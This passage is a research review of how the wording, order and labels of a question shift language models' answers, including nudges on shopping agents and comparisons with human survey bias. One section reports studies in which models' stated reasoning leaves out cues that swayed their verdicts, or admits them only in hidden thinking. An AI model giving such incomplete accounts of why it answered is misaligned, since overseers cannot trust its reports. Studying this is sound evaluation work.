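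Separating a model's stance from the form of the question requires a measure that doesn't involve saying yes or no. Huang asked each model to rate how acceptable each of two actions was, for example from 0 to 10, and repeated this with other scales and wordings. θ (theta) is the average difference between the two ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning a tie. The ratings also depend on form. Rewording the question typically moved a model's θ for a dilemma by 0.1 to 0.2, and little of that change was random. But θ varied across dilemmas by at least 1.35 in every configuration, so the ratings can still distinguish them.

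Huang then fitted this formula to each configuration:

*p*± = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50 percent at 0 and approaches 0 or 100 percent at the extremes. The number *m* is the model's susceptibility, or how far the form of the question shifts its stance. The number *s* describes decisiveness, and when it is small, even a weak stance produces nearly the same answer every time. It is separate from the temperature setting, which was 1 throughout while *s* ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

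The table works through a susceptibility of 0.2.

| Stance θ | *p*₊, with *s* = 0.2 | *p*₋, with *s* = 0.2 | Bias *b*, with *s* = 0.2 | Bias *b*, with *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 73% | 27% | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 95% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 (settled) | 99% | 95% | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The form of the question shifts the stance by the same amount in every row. At a tie, this is enough to reverse the usual answer. At 0.8, the model favours the action under either question, so its answers show almost no bias, although it is just as susceptible to the form. The more decisive model in the last column has a larger bias at the tie and a smaller one everywhere else.

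A low average bias can therefore mean that the form of the question has little effect on a model, or only that the test contained few questions on which the form could matter. Gemini 3 Flash had a low average, but only 3 of the 18 dilemmas were near a tie for it, and according to the fit, the average was low because a pull towards "no" and a pull towards the first position partly cancelled. For GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, 17 dilemmas were near a tie and the yes-no bias was still about zero. Huang's description of this model as robust is too generous, because its verdict attachment was +0.22 when it answered in letters, and the error margin for its susceptibility runs from −0.12 to +0.09.

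If susceptibility and decisiveness belong to the model and not to the set of dilemmas, they should predict the model's bias on new dilemmas. Huang tested this on Haiku 4.5 with ten new dilemmas, fixing the predictions before looking at any yes-no answers. The formula predicted a word bias of −0.44 and a position bias of −0.37. The measured values were close, at −0.49 and −0.32, but predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas (−0.33) would have done better. The formula explains well why bias concentrates near ties, but one test on one model gives little reason to trust it as a forecast.

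### Reasoning settings

Most of the models ran at more than one reasoning setting, but the setting was a poor guide to how much they reasoned. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven tokens, and at the "low" setting it used none on 96.5 percent of queries. Comparing "thinking on" with "thinking off" can therefore mean comparing two sets of answers that were both produced without any thinking.

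Where the Claude models did reason at length, the large biases shrank. The total yes-no bias moved towards zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5. At Sonnet 4.6's maximum setting, however, the position bias shrank from −0.13 to −0.02 while the bias towards the word "no" showed no clear change.

The smaller GPT models behaved differently:

| Model and setting | Typical reasoning tokens | Yes-no bias | Verdict attachment (letters) |
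|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, none | 0 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | 65 | +0.19 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high | 229 | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | 0 | −0.08 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 0 | −0.07 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 65 | −0.09 | +0.22 |

A little reasoning gave GPT-5.4 mini a yes-no bias that it didn't have before. Luna's yes-no bias stayed the same, but its verdict attachment fell by half, an improvement the usual test would not detect.

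Reasoning also moved these two models towards the cost-benefit action. The average θ of each was about 0.19 higher at the high setting than with no reasoning. Neither result is more the model's real opinion than the other, so a report of a model's stance should include the reasoning setting at which it was measured.

### Answers in the model's own words

If words like "yes" and labels like "B" cause the bias, a model could answer without them. Huang asked 21 of the configurations to state in their own words the one action they would take, and told them not to answer with yes, no or a letter. The request had twelve versions. A second model read each answer and recorded which of the two actions the first model had chosen, if either.

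The method depends on answers that take a side. Of 23,035 answers, 97.5 percent did so according to both of the models that Huang used as judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The judges gave the same verdict on 99.3 percent of the answers that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether an answer took a side, not which side it took. Swapping the order of the two actions in a judge's prompt never changed its verdict from one action to the other.

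Judges have an easier task than the models whose answers they read. A sentence such as "I would sign the resolution" leaves little to interpret, so the form of the question can have little effect on how they classify it. The high agreement shows that this second step adds almost no error, but the answers themselves may still be biased. A request for a course of action is itself one way of wording the question, and a model may respond to it differently from a request for approval.

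The better evidence is that the free answers broadly match the other measures. Across dilemmas, their typical correlation was 0.87 both with the ratings and with *z*, the stance from the yes-no pairs. But the correlation would stay the same if answering freely made a model more willing to act by the same amount on every dilemma. So the three methods mostly agree on which actions a model favours more than others, but not necessarily on how strongly it favours any of them.

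### Claims about a model's character

Researchers often give language models personality tests written for people and describe the scores as a profile of the model. These tests have the same problem as yes-no questions. Suppose a model agrees with every statement, always answering 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. It agrees with "I worry about things", which counts towards neuroticism, and with "I keep my cool", which counts against it. The model would score as anxious on a test made up only of the first kind of statement and as calm on a test made up only of the second.

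Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this contrast to separate traits from response bias, the habit of favoring one end of the scale regardless of the statement's content. On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent's average answer is trait + bias for the first kind of statement and 6 − trait + bias for the second. Half the first average minus half the second gives the trait, measured from the midpoint of 3. Half the sum of the averages, minus 3, gives the bias. The same calculation yields *z* and *b* from a pair of opposite questions. The model that always answers 4 averages 4 on both kinds, so its trait score is neutral and its bias is +1.

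The method can also check a whole group for bias. If people differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with the first kind of statement will agree less with the second, so the correlation between the two averages will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it will be positive. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item test of five personality traits to 56 models and compared them with 20,993 people. The correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models.

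Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models on these traits, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. The figures for models describe differences between models, not the share of any one model's answers that is biased. A ranking of models by neuroticism would therefore mostly rank them by how readily they choose high numbers. Excluding the five models that gave the same number to every statement did not change the pattern.

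The results are less certain for the strongest models, because only ten of the 56 models were proprietary, which Meyer and colleagues consider too few for separate conclusions. These ten were less biased than the open models, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness their typical bias was about the same as a typical person's. Among the open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the larger ones were only slightly less biased.

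Tests of behaviour need the same precaution. If a test of risk-taking always labels the riskier lottery B, a model biased towards the letter B will appear to prefer risk.

The direction of the bias also varies. In people, the familiar bias is acquiescence, a tendency to agree. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that models lean towards "no" instead, whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing. Most of the larger yes-no biases in Huang's results also point to "no", but GPT-5.4 mini's pointed to "yes" once it reasoned. Meyer and colleagues found that some models favoured one end of the scale and some the other.

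*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined earlier work that compared models' moral preferences with people's. In one of the dilemmas, described in Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, a self-driving car must either hit pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers. Relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change the models' choices. Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier findings about the models' moral judgements do not hold.

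That verdict applies to findings from a single form of question. Models can still have stable moral differences, and Huang found one that held through every change of form. In a dilemma based on events in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash gave the sacrificial cost-benefit action a θ of +0.99, while the average for the leading models was −0.67. The model rated the action acceptable whether high or low numbers meant acceptable. It also argued for the action before rating it, and chose the same action when it answered in its own words.

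## Justification: what asking for reasons changes

People use "justification" for three kinds of text: an explanation a model gives after its answer, reasoning it writes out before its answer, and the reasoning a thinking model produces in a separate passage before it writes anything for the user.

### Reasons before and after the answer

Only reasons that come before the answer can change it, because a model computes each token from the text so far. If a reply begins "Set B is closer, because both sets contain southern European countries", it gives the answer before the explanation starts. If the reply compares the countries first, the comparison could change which letter it gives. A thinking model's reasoning can also change the answer, because it comes before the reply.

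The request for reasons can affect the answer even when the reasons themselves can't, because the model processes words such as "with an explanation" or "don't explain it" before it answers. Answers that came with explanations may have been more careful than those without them in the text the model learned from.

The order of answer and explanation matters for Study 1 because the prompt didn't specify which should come first, and Brucks and Toubia do not report which GPT-4 gave first. GPT-4 was not a thinking model, so it could write out its reasoning before answering only if it explained first. In that case, the reasoning may have reduced the order and label biases. If it answered first, the reduction came from the wording of the request alone. An experiment with three conditions (letter only, letter then explanation, explanation then letter) would separate the effect of the reasoning from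 the effect of the wording.

### What the research on people predicts

Research on accountability suggests that people who expect to justify a choice are sometimes less influenced by irrelevant features of its presentation. If models behave similarly, asking them for reasons should weaken order and label bias. In people, though, the expectation works by changing how they think before they choose. A model that answers immediately has no chance to do this, so the prediction is stronger for models that reason first.

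Where the request for reasons is placed may also matter. Accountability helps people most when they learn of it before they see the evidence. Because of the causal mask, a request placed after the options cannot change how the model processes them, only how it uses them at later tokens. A request placed before the options could change both. Study 1 did not vary the placement of the request.

The poster experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests instead that asking for reasons would favour whichever option is easier to defend. In a model, this bias would depend on an option's content rather than its position, so counterbalancing the order would not reveal it. A justification request could therefore reduce order bias and still make the choices worse.

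Study 1 supports the accountability prediction in GPT-4 but not in GPT-3, where asking for an explanation strengthened the preference for the first option. The study can't test the other prediction, because the researchers drew the sets at random and neither was systematically easier to defend. Testing it would require options that differ in how easily their merits can be put into words.

### When reasoning makes the bias stronger

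Step-by-step prompting reduced position bias on MMLU in most of the models tested in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, but Buchanan and Foster found the opposite when models chose between investment portfolios. They told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, and estimated how much being in the first slot, which was always labelled A, added to an option's score.

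| Model | Advantage of first slot, no reasoning | Advantage, with reasoning | Worth in return, no reasoning | Worth in return, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

The advantage is measured in log-odds. If it applied in full to two portfolios that a model would otherwise choose equally often, the model would choose the first 54 percent of the time with an advantage of 0.17, and 93 percent of the time with 2.63. A negative number means an advantage for the second slot.

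Reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to the portfolios themselves, so part of the increase might only reflect more decisive choices. The last two columns correct for this by dividing each advantage by the model's estimated sensitivity to expected return, which gives the first slot's value in percentage points of return. The bias grew in all four models by this measure too. For Llama, being listed first was worth about as much as an extra 4.5 points of return without reasoning and 14.4 points with it.

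The reversal in Qwen3 8B is less surprising given that the model already favoured the second slot without reasoning on a randomly chosen set of portfolio pairs (an advantage of −0.97). The direction of its bias depends on which pairs the experimenter picks. Buchanan and Foster also give no margins of error for the estimates with reasoning, and all four models have only 8 or 9 billion parameters.

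It is also unclear how many choices the larger advantage changed, because Buchanan and Foster report how often the same slot won in both orders only for seven models without reasoning. For those models, the same slot never won in both orders in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It did in 14 percent of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42 percent of those where the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own measure.

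Reasoning can also strengthen the effect of labels. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five models compared two summaries written by the same language model, one labelled "LLM" and the other "TradML", for traditional machine learning. With an ordinary prompt, showing the labels moved between 29 and 51 percent of the probability towards the verdict they favoured. With a prompt for structured reasoning, the shift was larger in every model and reached 71 percent in Mistral. Unlike B and C, these labels have a meaning that the models can use in their reasoning.

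*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found in a broader test that longer thinking did not help much. The test covered framing and five other known human biases, with five business scenarios for each. Kraishan compared a neutral version of every scenario with a manipulated one and measured how far the average answer moved along the scale. The shift was slightly larger in the reasoning models than in their counterparts without reasoning. The difference was 3 percent of the scale, with a margin of error that includes zero. The shift also did not reliably shrink in any model as the model wrote more reasoning.

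Kraishan counted the reasoning tokens, which turned out to be necessary. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 on average, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. The study therefore can't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning. (In Huang's tests of moral questions, the large biases of the Claude models mostly shrank when the models did reason at length.)

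These results may differ because reasoning amplifies any lean that is consistent across its steps. Suppose a model writes a series of independent remarks about two options and picks the one that more of them favour. If the order gives each remark a 55 percent chance of favouring the first option, that option wins 63 percent of the time after 11 remarks and 84 percent after 101. On an exam question that the model can solve, most remarks favour the right answer, so adding remarks makes the model more likely to choose it. When two portfolios are equally good, the only consistent lean may come from the order. Real reasoning is not a vote among independent remarks, and none of these studies tests this explanation, but the example shows how more reasoning could reduce the bias in one task and increase it in another.

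### Choosing between a sound experiment and a flawed one

Most of the evidence about strong models comes from Tampered ML, a benchmark in which Ebadian and colleagues ask models to compare two designs for a machine learning experiment. They took the original designs from 981 published papers and had language models write a copy of each with one added flaw, such as tuning one method more than its rival or letting test data leak into training. A typical design is about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes 2 percent of it. The benchmark has 1,858 pairs, after the researchers removed those that some models found easy. They estimate that 86 percent of the pairs are valid, based on a review by people with graduate training in the field.

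The prompt has the model give its reasoning, then choose A or B, then rate its confidence. Most of the models were thinking models, often at a high or maximum setting, so they could reason twice before answering. Design A always comes first, so the results do not separate the effect of order from that of the label.

Each model judged every pair of designs in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the sound design in both orders for 43 percent of the pairs, in exactly one order for 47 percent, and in neither for 10 percent. Its accuracy in both orders was therefore 43 percent, while its accuracy per order, which counts each answer separately, was about 66 percent. A model that is right in exactly one order has chosen the same slot twice and so switched designs, which makes 47 percent its flip rate as well.

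Order probably accounts for a good part of the gap, though some of the flips must be luck because the models answered only once per order. Randomness alone could produce a similar gap if every pair were equally hard. A model with no order bias and a 66 percent chance of being right on every run would be right in both orders 44 percent of the time and in exactly one 45 percent. If some pairs were easier, an unbiased model with the same accuracy would flip less often. Chance would also split the one-order successes evenly between the two orders, but Ebadian and colleagues report that these successes usually came when the sound design was first.

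The researchers then checked whether these correct answers in only one order were lucky guesses by a model that tended to pick the first option. They gave Opus 4.7 each model's reasoning for the order it got right, with a description of the planted flaw. The reasoning counted as an exact match only if it identified the altered part of the design, how it had changed, and why that was a problem.

| Model | Right in exactly one order (% of pairs) | Reasoning matched the flaw exactly (% of those) |
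|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 92.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 75.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 86.4 |

For Opus 4.6, 801 of the 871 such cases matched exactly. In the other 70, it identified the right part of the design but gave a different reason. Two other models rechecked 80 of the exact matches from across the benchmark. One agreed with 79 and the other with 73.

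On this task, more reasoning effort helped every model whose effort the researchers could adjust to choose correctly in both orders more often, with smaller gains at the highest settings. That could come from better judgement of the designs, a weaker order bias or both. The choice of model mattered more than the effort setting. Claude Opus 5 at its lowest setting did at least as well as most other models at their best. At its main setting, it chose correctly in both orders on 77.9 percent of pairs, but the order still decided its answer on roughly one pair in six.

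Ebadian and colleagues also had models rate each design alone from 0 to 100, so order could not bias the ratings. Every model scored 4 to 19 points below its per-order accuracy. Opus 4.6 lost the least, as one would expect if order bias had been lowering its accuracy.

### Sound reasons for an order-dependent choice

Opus 4.6 can explain a flaw correctly and still choose the flawed design when the order changes, perhaps because the flaw is too weak a reason to settle the choice. Suppose a model gives the flaw a weight of 5 in favour of the sound design, gives some extra detail in the flawed design a weight of 4, and adds 2 for whichever design comes first. The sound design wins by 7 to 4 when it comes first and loses by 5 to 6 when it comes second. The model can cite the flaw in the first case and the extra detail in the second. Both reasons refer to real features of the designs, but neither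 mentions the order, which changed the outcome.

The audit covers only the order in which the model was right, so it does not measure how often this happens in the other order. But examples from the wrong answers fit the account. In one pair, the flawed design left certain failures out of a win rate. The model called this exclusion a red flag when the sound design came first, but when the sound design came second, it praised the exclusion for isolating the effect under study.

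Models often identified the relevant problem but dismissed it as standard practice, or treated a design as rigorous because it was more specific. In one case, a model preferred a design with a small data leak because the design disclosed it. The poster experiment would predict this, since detail, disclosure and convention are all easy to cite as reasons. But the benchmark has no condition without reasoning, so it cannot show that reasoning caused these preferences.

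On 896 of the harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the prompt said that one design contained a flaw, and better still when it named the type of flaw. They could evidently recognise many of the flaws that they had not treated as decisive without these hints.

Order affected the reasoning even when it didn't affect the answer. On pairs that a model got right in both orders, several models reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the sound design came second. The pattern was strongest in the Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5, and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini rated its confidence as high on every pair, so its ratings can't be used to measure the effect of order. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the lower confidence, because the reasoning was also longer on pairs where confidence stayed the same.

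Perhaps the models favour the first design early on and need more text to reverse that preference when it is wrong. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a similar pattern in estimation questions where a model's values favour one side of a threshold. Most models reasoned for longer and made more estimates when their first estimate was on what the paper calls the "bad" side. Longer reasoning was associated with less bias, but the first estimate may have caused both. Similarly, a model may reason at length about two designs because it started from the wrong one, in which case the length would not be evidence that longer reasoning makes judgement more reliable.

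### Whether stated reasons reveal the influence

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. The usual test adds a cue to the prompt, selects the cases where the cue changes the answer, and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did influential early work on this in 2023. Kraishan summarises it as showing that step-by-step explanations can rationalise answers without mentioning the cues those answers depend on.

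Thinking models acknowledge a cue's influence more often, at least when the cue is obvious. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added sentences such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to MMLU questions. When the cue changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek's non-thinking model.

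The text the researcher reads also matters. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93 percent of its thinking passages and in none of its visible answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8 and 5.3 percent. A user who sees only the final explanation would miss nearly all of these admissions. The rates depend on the scoring method, though. Two automatic classifiers in the same study put overall faithfulness at 69.7 and 82.6 percent.

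Models that judge texts tend not to mention labels that influence their verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented dates to pairs of answers and stories, and GPT-4o and Gemini favoured those labelled as new over those labelled as old. On the stories, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percent and Gemini's by 4 percent. The justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that an author's age also influenced verdicts but almost never appeared in the explanations. The explanations never mentioned the author's gender either, but gender had no systematic effect on the verdicts.

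*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) rejects the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint only while checking its finished answer, after reasoning without it. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint's subtle bias builds up over many steps. If so, each step could fairly describe what the model was weighing, even though the hint had influenced which considerations came up. The paper proposes restarting the reasoning from different points to find where the answer shifts.

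Most of these cues are easier for a model to report than order. A model can quote a professor's opinion from the prompt, but the effect of order is a difference between two prompts, and the model is given only one of them. When Opus 4.6 is given the sound design first, nothing in the text indicates that it would have chosen differently with the designs reversed. Models therefore probably acknowledge order and lettering less often than the rates for hints suggest. A user who wants to know whether order decided an answer will learn more from swapping the options than from reading the explanation.

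## Whether the effects resemble those in people

People and language models both change their answers when only the form of a question changes, but the effects may not be alike in other ways. For example, both could be sensitive to the order of the options while one favours the first and the other the last. A fuller comparison would cover whether the same features of a question affect both, and whether the effects have the same direction, are equally large, and grow stronger under the same conditions.

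### Which changes matter to both

Tjuatja and colleagues took opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's panel of American adults and altered them in five ways known to affect people's answers.

| Change to the question | What people tend to do | Question pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for agreement with a statement | Agree | 176 |
| Ask about "forbidding" instead of "not allowing" | Say yes less often | 40 |
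| Reverse the options | Favour the top of a written list | 271 |
| Add "don't know" to a scale with a middle option | Split undecided answers between the two | 126 |
| Remove the middle option | Move to the mild options beside it | 126 |

They also made three kinds of spelling error that should not affect people, such as scrambling the inner letters of words ("private" became "pvarite"). This brought the set to 2,578 question pairs. The nine models were seven versions of Llama 2 and two of GPT-3.5, all from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

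The spelling errors significantly changed the answers of all nine models. Llama 2 70B behaved most like people overall, but the errors still shifted its answers on the questions used for three of the five biases. But nobody gave the misspelled questions to people. The expectation that people would ignore the errors came from earlier research, and people who can read a scrambled word might still give a different opinion.

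*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025), a University of Bamberg study, gave people and five open models the same altered instructions for two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. Each task had a basic instruction and nine variants. Ten people judged each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. The models answered 100 times for each text and version.

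Li and colleagues compared the answers under each variant with those under the basic instruction. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions diverge. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The higher figure for people may not mean they are more sensitive, because ten answers are a small sample. If half of the population finds a text offensive, two random groups of ten will differ by nearly two answers on average, even with identical instructions.

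The variation between changes is more informative. The standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the models' answers depended much more on which change the researchers made.

| Change and task | Range across models | People | Statistically significant in people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels reversed (offensiveness) | 0.18–0.48 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Labels shuffled (emotion) | 0.12–0.25 | 0.29 | No |
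| Labels misspelled (offensiveness) | 0.09–0.51 | 0.29 | No |
| Labels misspelled (emotion) | 0.14–0.35 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Labels replaced by synonyms (emotion) | 0.35–0.48 | 0.44 | Yes |
| Explanation requested (emotion) | 0.11–0.23 | 0.32 | No |
| Told to be careful (emotion) | 0.04–0.09 | 0.34 | Yes |

Replacing the labels had a large effect on both people and models. Telling them to be careful changed people's answers but hardly affected the models' answers. Asking people for an explanation roughly doubled the time they took, to about 16 minutes, but did not detectably change the emotions they named.

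Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than models. Their significance tests make this less clear, since reversed labels changed people's offensiveness ratings and typing errors changed their emotion ratings. The tests also treat all answers as independent, although each person judged about 20 texts under one version of the instructions. A few people with unusual ratings could therefore produce a difference that looks like an effect of the instructions.

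### Whether the effects point the same way

None of the nine models that Tjuatja and colleagues tested shifted its answers in the same direction as people on all five biases, and some shifted significantly the other way. The test questions may account for part of this. In one example, the change to "forbid" altered the substance of the question as well as the verb, from whether voting is a privilege that can be limited to whether it is a fundamental right.

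Order effects give the clearest comparison between the direction of bias in models and in people. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) applied ten changes to questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, in more than 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models. Every model favoured the last option. Larger models were generally more stable, but paraphrasing still affected all of them.

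Whether this is "human-like" depends on the kind of survey, because people tend to favour late options mainly in lists read aloud. A prompt does not clearly match either a spoken or a written list. The whole list remains available to the model, as on a page, but the causal mask hides later options while the model processes earlier ones, as when someone hears a list.

Models also show no single direction of bias to compare with the human one. GPT-4 favoured the first option in Brucks and Toubia's experiment, and other models reversed their preference when the quality of the options changed. A model that matches people on one questionnaire may therefore not match them on another.

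### How strongly nudges affect models

A nudge is a change in choice architecture that steers people without taking any option away. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) compared 14 models with people who had played the same game in an earlier study. In the game, a table shows several baskets and what each kind of prize is worth, but hides how many of each prize the baskets contain. The player can pay to reveal individual numbers before choosing a basket.

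Suppose the three prizes are worth 2, 8 and 20 points, and a basket holds 5, 4 and 6 of them, respectively. The basket is worth 10 + 32 + 120 = 162 points. A player who spent 2 points to reveal each of three numbers before choosing it would earn 156.

One version of the game offered a default basket that the player could accept or decline. People chose that basket 88 percent of the time when it was offered as the default and 51 percent when it was not marked as one. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini always chose the default. Stronger reasoning models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people.

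Another version suggested a random basket. People accepted 35 percent of suggestions made before they had chosen and 25 percent of those made afterwards. Many models accepted more in both cases, but o3 Mini accepted only 7 percent of the later suggestions. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), an earlier analysis of eight of the models, reported that Claude 3 Haiku accepted 99 percent of early suggestions.

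Models that react more strongly than people do not always earn less. The default was usually a good choice because it was the basket with the most prizes in total. When the default was offered, people's average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179. Models that accepted it automatically did at least as well as people who thought about it. The random suggestions are better evidence of a weakness, because most models earned 137 to 166 points with them, while people earned 171 to 174.

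A third nudge, called highlighting, reduced the points charged for revealing one prize's numbers from 3 to 1. When the highlighted prize was not the most valuable, people looked there first 57 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for GPT-4o and 95 percent for GPT-5 Mini. Some response to this nudge makes sense because it changes the charge as well as the presentation.

### Models as shopping agents

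Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested nudges in a more realistic setting. They had 17 models browse an online shop, compare two products and put one in the basket. They used 50 pairs of products and ten messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", which appeared on the first product, the second or neither. They repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and then with pairs that had equal ratings and prices. Thirty people also made 50 choices each, but only for the original pairs.

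The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen. A negative number for order means the model favoured the product it viewed second.

| Chooser | Viewed first, original pairs | Viewed first, equal rating and price | Message, original pairs | Message, equal rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | not tested | 9.9 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | −5.1 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
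| o3 | 13.4 | −4.1 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −23.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −47.4 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | −39.5 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 92.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | −12.8 | 1.4 | 9.7 |

The paper reports that the models were more susceptible than people on every dimension it measured. But on the original pairs, the only ones that people also saw, the messages had a larger estimated effect on eight of the 17 models than on people, and a smaller one on the other nine. The most dramatic figures come from the matched pairs, which have no human comparison.

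The paper's overall ranking, in which every model is more sensitive than people, also includes sensitivity to ratings and prices, but preferring the cheaper or better-rated of two similar products is usually reasonable. Some of the messages also changed the offer ("Buy 1 Get 1 Free") or gave relevant information (a reviewer's top pick). The order effects are harder to explain as reasonable choices. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the product it saw first, whatever the ratings, and people showed no comparable effect.

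### The dispute over nudges in people

The evidence on people is itself uncertain. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of *d* = 0.43. Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.43 puts the average nudged person ahead of about 67 percent of people who were not nudged.

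Mertens et al. acknowledged moderate publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues argue that the bias was severe. When they adjusted for it by combining several statistical models, the average effect size fell to 0.04, which would put the average nudged person ahead of about 52 percent of people who were not nudged.

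Their title is somewhat stronger than their results. The data were about equally likely whether or not the average effect was zero. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11, with weak evidence that it was above zero. The evidence was also indecisive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults. They found signs that effects varied between studies, so some nudges may work even if the average is close to zero. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects to averaging such different interventions at all.

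A later synthesis is consistent with the reply. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a combined analysis of 14 meta-analyses, with about 30 million participants, in which the average effect was small and indistinguishable from zero after correction.

This dispute matters when researchers compare a model with published human effects. If those effects are too large, a model that matches them is more sensitive than people are. The dispute does not directly affect the basket game or the shopping experiment, because both measured people on the same task as the models. The basket game also shows how much the human benchmark depends on the task, since its default raised people's choice of the basket by 37 percentage points.

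### When the effects grow or shrink

People with firm opinions are usually less affected by how a survey asks about them. Tjuatja and colleagues tested for this pattern by measuring how evenly a model spread its answers over the options:

uncertainty = −(Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*) / log₂ *n*

Here *n* is the number of options and *pᵢ* is the share of answers that went to option *i*. The uncertainty is 0 if all 50 answers name the same option, and 0.5 if they split evenly between two of four options. Uncertainty had no detectable relation to the size of the biases in seven of the nine models, and a weak relation in the other two.

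This measure can make a bias look like confidence, though. A model that always answers A has an uncertainty of 0, but reversing the options changes its choice every time. Huang's separate ratings avoid this problem, and the biases they revealed were largest near a tie. The shopping agents fit that pattern too, as the messages' effect on GPT-5 rose from 13 to 53 points once the products had equal ratings and prices. So models may resemble people here more than the 2023 results suggested.

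More reasoning reduced some nudge effects. In the basket game, GPT-5 accepted the default 99 percent of the time at minimal reasoning effort. At medium effort, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all accepted the default less often than people did. For GPT-5, medium effort cost roughly 100 times as much as minimal effort. But Gemini 2.5 Pro followed unhelpful highlights more often at medium effort than at low.

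People may differ in this respect. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review of research on emotion and decision-making, people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately.

### Similar effects with different causes

Explanations of these effects in people usually involve effort, fatigue or memory. In Krosnick and Alwin's account of survey order, someone reading a list may settle for the first acceptable answer to save effort, while someone hearing it remembers the last options best. The basket game comes from a similar theory, in which people weigh the benefit of more information against the mental effort of using it.

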